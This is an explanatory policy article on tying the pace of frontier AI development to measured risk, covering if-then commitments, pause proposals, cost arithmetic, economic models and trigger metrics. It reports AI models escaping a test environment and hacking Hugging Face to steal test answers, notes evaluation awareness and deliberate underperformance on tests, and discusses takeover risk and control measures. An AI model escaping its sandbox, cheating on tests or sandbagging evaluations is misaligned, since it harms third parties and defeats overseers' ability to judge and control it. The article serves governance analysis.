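# Conditioning the pace of AI development on the measured risk of individual systems

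## What it means to tie the pace of AI development to measured risk

The pace of AI development is the speed at which companies train more capable AI models, use them internally and release them. Since at least 2023, people in and around the industry have argued over whether anyone should limit it. Some proposals would make the permitted pace depend on tests and other evidence about a particular system or its developer. Under such a conditional rule, a company whose model has a dangerous ability would have to hold back until its protections were good enough, while a company whose model lacks that ability could continue. A uniform rule would set the same limit for every developer it covers, whatever their test results. Some people want neither kind of limit. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including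 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Where the pace can change

Developers begin building a frontier model with pretraining, in which they run enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) until it predicts the data well. This takes a great deal of time and computing power, or compute, so a limit at this stage can be a cap on compute or a ban on starting. In post-training, developers make the model useful by rewarding it for completing tasks, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Much of a model's practical ability comes from post-training and from the tools that developers attach afterwards, so a single check after pretraining would miss a good deal of that ability.

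Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The internal use that worries people most is AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation helps to build the next one faster, the result is called recursive self-improvement, and limits on release do little to slow it. Dangerous events can also happen before release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

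Release is the last stage. A developer can open a model to everyone at once or to selected customers first. It can also publish the weights, after which anyone can run and modify the model and nobody can recall it. Governments can intervene at this stage too. According to Nolan, in the summer of 2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

Some analysts do not count a delayed release as pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) counts limits on compute or on AI research automation, but not holding finished models back for longer, because capabilities inside the companies keep growing as fast as before. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a similarly narrow definition, in which pacing means moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction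 build AIs above a specified capability level. A wider sense of "pace" that includes delayed releases is useful because many real policies act on deployment, but one should ask which stage any claimed slowdown affected. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in September 2026 in training and evaluating the company's most capable models, which halted the growth of capability itself, whereas a postponed launch does not necessarily do so.

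### The parts of a conditional rule

The best-known kind of conditional rule is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to any terrorist with access to it. Anyone writing a conditional rule has to settle on a trigger, a way to measure it, a threshold, a response, who decides, and a condition for resuming, as the biological version of this example shows.

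The trigger is the measured quantity on which the rule depends. In Karnofsky's example, it is the chance that a malicious novice, advised by the model, would succeed in producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The novice likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. The threshold is the value of the trigger at which something has to change, and Karnofsky suggests a chance of success above 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

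Nobody can measure that chance directly. The ideal experiment would give reasonably talented novices basic equipment, ordinary reference sources and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many people in each group made and released the pathogen. Since this is out of the question, evaluators approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, find out where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often used much simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than advising on a weapon, so a poor score is good evidence that the model would make a poor adviser, but a high score is much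 weaker evidence that it would make a good one.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. This help is essential because a different prompt, further training or better tools can bring out an ability that the first round of testing missed. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, since it may score well by having memorised similar questions.

Suppose 12 percent of novices succeeded with the model and 11 percent of the control group succeeded without it. The result would be over the 10 percent threshold, even though the model added almost nothing. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would establish both how often assisted novices succeed and whether they outperform the control group. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which of these counts, or require both. Because the practical tests are so rough, Karnofsky allows for a buffer, requiring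 protections when the tests suggest the model is getting near the dangerous capability, without waiting for clear proof that it has reached it.

The response is what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold. In the weapon example, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of it, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Such protections are called safeguards, and they include misuse filters, monitoring and security against theft. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing further development when the warning signs appear, so a rule about protections also limits the pace of development. Other conditional rules have milder responses, such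 as restricting who may use a model or moving staff and compute from capability work to safety work.

Someone has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the voluntary policies of 2024, companies did this themselves, though some gave their boards a role and said they intended to commission outside audits. Karnofsky describes testing safeguards by red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to break through them and approves them only if it fails. He did not expect self-judgement to be enough in the long run, and wanted regulators and qualified external auditors to back the commitments. A more recent idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to this in September 2026 (Amodei 2026, *We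 Must Pace the Frontier*).

The rule also sets a condition for resuming. In the weapon example, the developer may go ahead once both safeguards are in place, with no fixed date. A company that prepared its safeguards in advance might lose no time, and one that could not devise adequate safeguards might wait indefinitely. The delay begins with evidence about what the model can do and ends with evidence about how well the protections around it work. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 has the same split. Its thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, while permission to pass the first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor the model.

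A rule can depend on a model's propensity as well as its capability. Propensity is how often a model does something harmful or forbidden when it has the chance. The Hugging Face break-in involved both. The models were able to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, and they used that ability on a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates propensity testing because the model may then behave differently than it would elsewhere.

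A developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the weapon example, the developer might argue that the model cannot give useful advice, or that it can but the safeguards would stop anyone from getting it. The AI Futures Project would base an entire conditional rule on such assessments. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's operations create over a coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a ceiling, for example a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.

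### Uniform rules, and no limit

The AI Futures Project lists that risk ceiling alongside several simpler options. One is a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier capabilities. Another would require every frontier company to spend, say, at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. A third would bar companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. To enforce this last rule, an auditor has to know when a model's training ended and what the staff are using it for, but not how dangerous it is.

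Some proposals are stricter. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a stop of around ten years on training new frontier models. Manufacturers would build the stop into the hardware by producing only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Two of the researchers explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international deal.

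Some proposals are hard to classify as conditional or unconditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. That is a condition, but no developer could satisfy it by testing its own model. The compute shares are also close to the boundary, because the government would adjust them as measured capabilities rose, but every company would still face the same shares. A reasonable test for a conditional rule is whether it could allow two developers with different results to proceed at different speeds.

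The remaining position is that government should not limit the pace at all. President Trump took this position in September 2026, rejecting a slowdown and arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that sets no limit on pace can still pass other laws about AI, and a company can still slow down for its own reasons.

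### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first widely known demand for a slowdown was an open letter in March 2023, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts. It called for a uniform pause of at least six months, during which all AI labs would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Late that year, companies began publishing conditional policies, often called scaling policies, and by the time of Karnofsky's paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had fairly detailed ones.

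The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need a way to buy time. They add that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

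The signers ask for the means to slow AI development later. They do not ask any company to pause or slow down now, and they set no date for doing so. They also name no trigger, threshold or response, so supporters of uniform rules and supporters of conditional rules could both sign without contradiction. CNN's report (Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*) blurred the request by presenting it as a call to slow development, whereas The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* correctly described the statement as "not a call to stop".

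The confusion is understandable, because some people close to the statement want more than its text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that week that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that his company had helped shape the statement's language. Others signed with doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

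A GitHub user's copy of the launch-day list (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. A rough count from that evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts and quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the signers at only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The list is unusual for the seniority of its signers, who include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. By the time it had grown to 1,386 names, it also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global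 effort to manage risks* noted that OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Within two months Amodei was using the phrase for something more immediate, arguing in his September essay that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. He said pacing means taking enough time to align models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming the work, and does not mean halting training. This is a conditional rule in outline, but he stated no threshold. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

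## The case for and against judging each system separately

Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, take the dangers of automated AI research seriously, but in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion they warned against slowing AI lightly, because the technology could bring new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. If only a few frontier models are dangerous, a uniform delay holds up the others without making anyone safer. A conditional rule avoids this only to the extent that tests can identify the dangerous models.

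### Arguments for a conditional rule

People disagree about how fast AI will improve, and a policy that depends on them agreeing may never be adopted. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, presents conditional commitments as a way around this. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply, while someone who expects those capabilities next year gets a promise that takes effect when it is needed. The two only have to agree on which dangers to test for and what protections each would require. Fist and Khan apply the same argument to automated AI research, where people disagree about whether shortages of compute or data will prevent a rapid acceleration.

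Sceptics who accept this bargain still take on some burdens. Tests cost money and sometimes raise false alarms. Protections can also be expensive, and Painter describes a worry that a 30-person AI company might have to stop its research and put the whole team on security. Sceptics also have a reason to argue for a high threshold, so the dispute about forecasts can become a dispute about where to set the threshold.

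Unlike a fixed delay, a conditional rule gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because better safeguards let them move sooner. Painter says that company leaders tend to see the people who build more capable models as essential to the business, and safety as nice to have. Once a company has promised to halt without adequate protections, safety work could become the "rate-limiting step" on its next model. He reports that companies with such policies have put more people and money into safety and security. METR advises many of these companies, so he is well placed to notice, but he gives no figures.

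Fist and Khan add that a limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move staff and compute into spreading existing AI through the economy, or into cyberdefence, biodefence and better safeguards, and some of this work would make it safe to speed up again later. They also fear that politicians without a prepared rule might respond badly to a crisis, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of bad policy.

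### Comparing the expected costs

Simple arithmetic shows how accurate the tests have to be. Suppose a developer has built a new model, and p is the chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss L. Delaying any model causes a loss D, and for now assume that a delay averts L completely. With no limit, the expected loss is pL. With a uniform delay, it is D, whether or not the model is dangerous.

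A conditional rule relies on a test, which catches a share s of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on a share f of the safe ones. A dangerous model slips through with probability p(1 − s), and society then suffers the loss. Society pays for a delay whenever the alarm sounds, which happens with probability ps + (1 − p)f. The expected cost is therefore:

p(1 − s)L + [ps + (1 − p)f]D

Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, delaying any model causes a loss of 10, and the test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The expected loss per model is 50 with no limit and 10 if every model is delayed. If only flagged models are delayed and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous ones, the expected loss is 11.35, slightly more than from delaying everything. Missed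 dangerous models account for 10 of that, and delays for 1.35. If the test catches 90 percent, the expected loss falls to 6.4. The two rules break even when the test catches about 83 percent.

False alarms matter much less. A test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models and never raised a false alarm would still leave a cost of 10.4, because each miss costs a hundred times as much as a delay. The ranking also depends heavily on p:

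| Chance that the model is dangerous | No limit | Uniform delay | Conditional rule, test catches 80% | Conditional rule, test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 3.07 | 2.08 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 11.35 | 6.40 |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | 42.40 | 22.60 |

With the 80 percent test, the conditional rule has the lowest expected loss of the three policies when p is between roughly 0.13 and 4.3 percent. With the 90 percent test, the upper limit rises to about 8.3 percent. People who accept the same formula and the same test could therefore favour no limit, a conditional rule or a uniform delay, depending on their estimate of p. The choice also depends on L, the size of the loss. If L were 10,000 and p were still 5 percent, the test would have to catch more than 98 percent of dangerous models for the conditional rule to be better than a uniform delay. Anyone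 who counts human extinction among the possible losses would set L higher still.

D is also hard to determine. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two downsides of delay: people alive today get the benefits of safe superintelligence later, and civilisation as a whole may be less secure in the meantime. The essay still concludes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI capabilities a good deal. It mainly questions whether restraint is feasible in practice, especially between countries.

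The formula assumes that a delay averts the loss, which is true only if somebody uses the time to fix the problem and no rival builds the same thing meanwhile. It also treats s as a known, fixed number, although nobody knows how well current tests would catch a catastrophic danger, and they may work less well on a model that recognises them. It leaves out the incentive that Painter describes, which could lower p under a conditional rule. Finally, it covers only one model. In the 5 percent example with the 80 percent test, each new model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and slipping through. Over 20 models, the chance that at least one dangerous model slips through is about 18 percent if the misses are independent. They probably aren't, since a flaw that hides the danger in one model may well hide it in the next.

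### Late triggers, the burden of proof and the race

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a test may also come after the danger has appeared. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous capability, so a developer may find out only after training it. Governments then have to control how people use the model as well as what anyone trains next. If the model can do AI research, it might find more efficient training methods, which would weaken any later limit on hardware. The Hugging Face break-in is a milder example, since the models did the damage during a test. Karnofsky's buffer is one answer, but an earlier trigger will also stop more harmless models, and with a large enough buffer the rule becomes hard to distinguish from a uniform delay.

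The burden of proof is a separate difficulty. Under most if-then commitments, development continues until evaluators find evidence of danger. Painter said in early 2025 that the case for a model's safety was usually an argument from inability: evaluators set harder and harder tasks until the model failed, and treated those failures as the limit of its abilities. That argument was already getting harder to make. METR had written AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and models did about as well on them as the humans did in their first two hours. Once a model passes every task, evaluators no longer have that evidence of safety, but they also have no proof of danger. The rule's default then determines whether development may continue.

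Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that required positive evidence of safety would have stopped the release. But inconclusive tests would then hold up every developer, including those with harmless models, which would make judging each system separately less attractive.

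Developers have the best evidence about the risks of their systems, but they also have an interest in how those risks are judged. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) observe that developers often want to go further than regulators do, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs about the risks honestly. They look for the rule that does best for the regulator in the worst case, where the process by which people learn about the technology is as unfavourable as possible. That rule combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation. This is an argument for uniform limits where regulators cannot check what developers tell them.

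The danger may also come more from the race as a whole than from any single model. Fist and Khan imagine jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity happening every week or even every day. Each model might be tolerable on its own, but defenders would have no time to prepare for the next. They also worry that a company could gain enormous power over everyone else by using far better models internally than the public can get. An evaluator could test every model separately and find neither problem. A conditional rule can deal with some of this if its trigger covers more than the individual model, such as how fast a company's AI systems are improving their successors. Fist and Khan would set their thresholds on research activities. Competitive pressure would remain, because a company that waits gives its rivals time to win over its customers and investors.

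### The proposal for a uniform halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to stop, and their paper contains a draft international agreement led by the United States and China. They later presented it at a 2026 conference as a way to carry out the ban on superintelligence proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

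The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations involved, known as FLOP. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

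Inspectors would enforce this by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. By the estimate they use, it falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a developer could match a model at the upper limit with a training run below the lower one, which nobody would be monitoring.

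The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with years of proven success, consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to build it. As with the open letter's ban, no developer could meet these conditions by testing its own model. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to count on alignment being solved that quickly. They also reject a plan favoured by several companies to have early AI systems do the alignment research, because those systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough.

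They argue from the size of the possible loss, citing experts who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent and noting that governments strictly control far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power. Anyone who accepts both that figure and their doubts about testing has good reason to prefer a halt to a conditional rule. They list considerable drawbacks to a halt: the world would forgo the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. On the last point, they reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They concede that nobody can predict how well the agreement would hold against secret projects, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

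### Slowing now in order to be able to stop later

Christiano reached a less drastic conclusion in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks on the risk of an AI takeover that he gave in Toronto in November 2026. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version, Christiano thinks AI development should "probably slow down" already, and stay slow until companies' security, governance and handling of risk are good enough to make a later, more important slowdown possible. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and advised METR when it developed the first conditional commitments in 2023. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

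Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and humans could not stop them. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at about even. He stresses that such numbers are subjective opinions and don't come from a quantitative model. As part of his evidence, he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in AI research, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

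Paul Christiano explains his reasons for slowing early most clearly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Even if they did notice, stopping at that point would be risky because their security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it could well be stolen by thieves who had no reason to wait.

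This objection is to relying on a conditional rule today, and it allows for one later. A rule to stop if the model is dangerous is useful only if someone can detect the danger and the company can stop safely, and Christiano would use a slowdown to make both possible. It is less clear how much of a slowdown he wants. Zvi's summary has him calling for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress, which is stronger than Wiblin's "probably slow down", while in the interview Christiano says it is likely that the process will need slowing "in some way". His case also depends on a forecast that many people reject, so it lacks the main political attraction of if-then commitments, which a sceptic can accept without sharing anyone's timeline. Zvi points to another likely crux, which is whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, carried out by a much more capable model, could grow into something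 humanity could not reverse.

### What economists' models say about waiting

All these positions include a view about how people find out what is dangerous. Two economic models show how much this matters. Both deal with how fast society adopts a risky technology, not how fast companies train new AI systems, so they apply most directly to release and use.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

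Let μ be the current belief that a disaster will eventually happen, λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and H the present value of what society loses when a sector is stuck. A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain in output exceeds μ × λ × η × H. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and the odds of one shrink at the rate λ. If the starting belief is 20 percent and λ is 0.1 per year, ten years without a disaster would reduce the belief to about 8 percent. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and spread gradually to the rest. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and accelerates only when society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

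Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after an initial period. They assume that damage rises with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if society can't abandon it. Faster growth also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the benefit, since more of it lies in the future. Expecting rapid AI progress is therefore not by itself a reason to adopt AI quickly.

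All this assumes that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which harms show up only through use. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

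Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and a benefit in the second period is worth 90 percent of the same benefit in the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If people can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 percent, because the first period works as an experiment. (The cutoff printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript would give 61 percent because of a sign error, but his own payoffs give 39.) If adoption is irreversible, people can't withdraw the technology when it proves harmful, so full adoption makes sense only below about 15 percent. At 25 percent, the best choice is to adopt halfway.

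Developers can learn about some risks of frontier AI in the lab, by running capability evaluations while everyone else waits. Other harms, such as the effect of chatbots on pupils, may become visible only once many people use a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. Gans's argument for speed is therefore reasonable where harms would be visible, limited and correctable. It does not apply to the takeover that Christiano fears, because people would learn that adoption was a mistake only from the catastrophe itself. Gans himself separates concerns about catastrophe from the more familiar harms he has in mind, such as misinformation and job losses.

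### AI as normal technology, and liability alone

One group of critics thinks that society will usually have the chance to learn and correct its mistakes with AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology grew out of a 2025 essay of the same name by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A 2026 essay in the newsletter, responding to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects the assumption that an AI agent outside its developers' control is inherently catastrophic. It argues for identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defences against each.

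The essay puts more weight on control, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model, than on alignment. According to the essay, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI did not use them. It recommends investing in research on controlling more capable agents, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changing companies so that staff adopt those tools. It also describes standards for how companies organise themselves as a key way to pace frontier development. These standards would apply to every company whether or not a model had reached a threshold, and they would slow development only as much as careful work requires.

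In support of judging each system separately, the essay points out that the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, small failures will give warning of larger ones. Scher and colleagues expect that it won't, because the hardest alignment problems would appear only in systems too capable for people to recover from a failure. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this, since they all involved systems below that level. The essay also acknowledges that its 2025 predecessor paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

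Other people would rely on liability, and let companies set their own pace knowing that they will have to pay for the harm they cause. In September 2026, participants in a ChinaTalk podcast discussed this idea alongside a rebuttal of Amodei's call for pacing, written by David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI. They considered whether product liability could serve the same purpose as pacing, and how many cancer cures would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Liability is attractive because no regulator has to decide in advance which model is dangerous, and a company with a safe product isn't delayed.

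Economic theory partly supports this position. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and taxing each sector for the harm it risks can bring adoption to the best pace. Making companies liable for the full harm would work similarly, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay, and a company that can lose no more than its own assets has too little reason to avoid one. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, banning the technology from its most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough can still be better than leaving companies alone.

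The Hugging Face break-in counts against relying on liability alone, because OpenAI already had its reputation to protect and still neglected known precautions. Defenders of liability can answer that the law was unclear about who is liable when an AI agent attacks a third party. AI as Normal Technology recommends that policymakers make companies clearly responsible for what their agents do, but it also calls for investment in control.

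## What a rule can measure: compute, capability, behaviour, safeguards and incidents

Anyone who prefers a conditional rule to a halt or to liability has to decide what the rule will measure. Timing makes the choice hard. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, but compute is a poor guide to what the finished model will do. An incident is far better evidence of danger, but it is available only after the damage has occurred.

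| Trigger | How people measure it | Available before training ends? | How closely it tracks harm | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count arithmetic operations | Yes | Loosely, and less so each year | Use more efficient methods, or move work outside the run |
| Pretraining perplexity | Score predictions on unseen text | Yes, during pretraining | Loosely | Put the gains into post-training |
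| General capability index | Combine scores from many benchmarks | Only roughly, from partly trained versions | Moderately | Make the model underperform on purpose |
| Time horizon | Compare a model's successes with the time people need | Only roughly | Moderately, mainly for software work | Same as above |
| Specific dangerous capability | Test the steps towards a named harm | Only roughly | Closely, for that harm alone | Make little effort to bring the ability out |
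| Propensity | Count harmful actions in tests or real use | Not for the finished model | Closely, if the tests resemble real use | Train the model on the tests |
| Safeguards | Have experts attack them | Partly, since security can come first | Closely, alongside capability | Hire weak attackers |
| AI research automation | Study staff time, spending, permissions and output | Yes, for the company's current work | Indirectly, through speed and oversight | Relabel work, or report selectively |
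| Past incidents | Count and grade them | Yes, for earlier models | Directly, but late | Look less hard for them |

### Training compute and perplexity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a language model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or part of a word), it is roughly six times the product of the number of weights and the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

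The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Neither threshold capped training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, treat both as proxies for capability, but warn that compute is a coarse proxy and that its relationship to capability changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. Toh and Jain would therefore place a model under stricter control because its training run was large, but would not exempt one because its training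 run was small.

A rule that measures only compute can also miss a change in how fast a company's models are improving. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Developers can also move computation out of the training run that the rule counts, such as by having an existing model write training data for the next one.

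OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, avoids part of this problem because it improves with better methods as well as with more compute. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining perplexity and asked other companies to do the same. Developers can track perplexity during pretraining. But it depends on the text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so a fair comparison needs common, secret test material. It also leaves out everything a model gains in post-training, and there is no known perplexity at which a model becomes able to help build a weapon.

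### Capability indices and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts many benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

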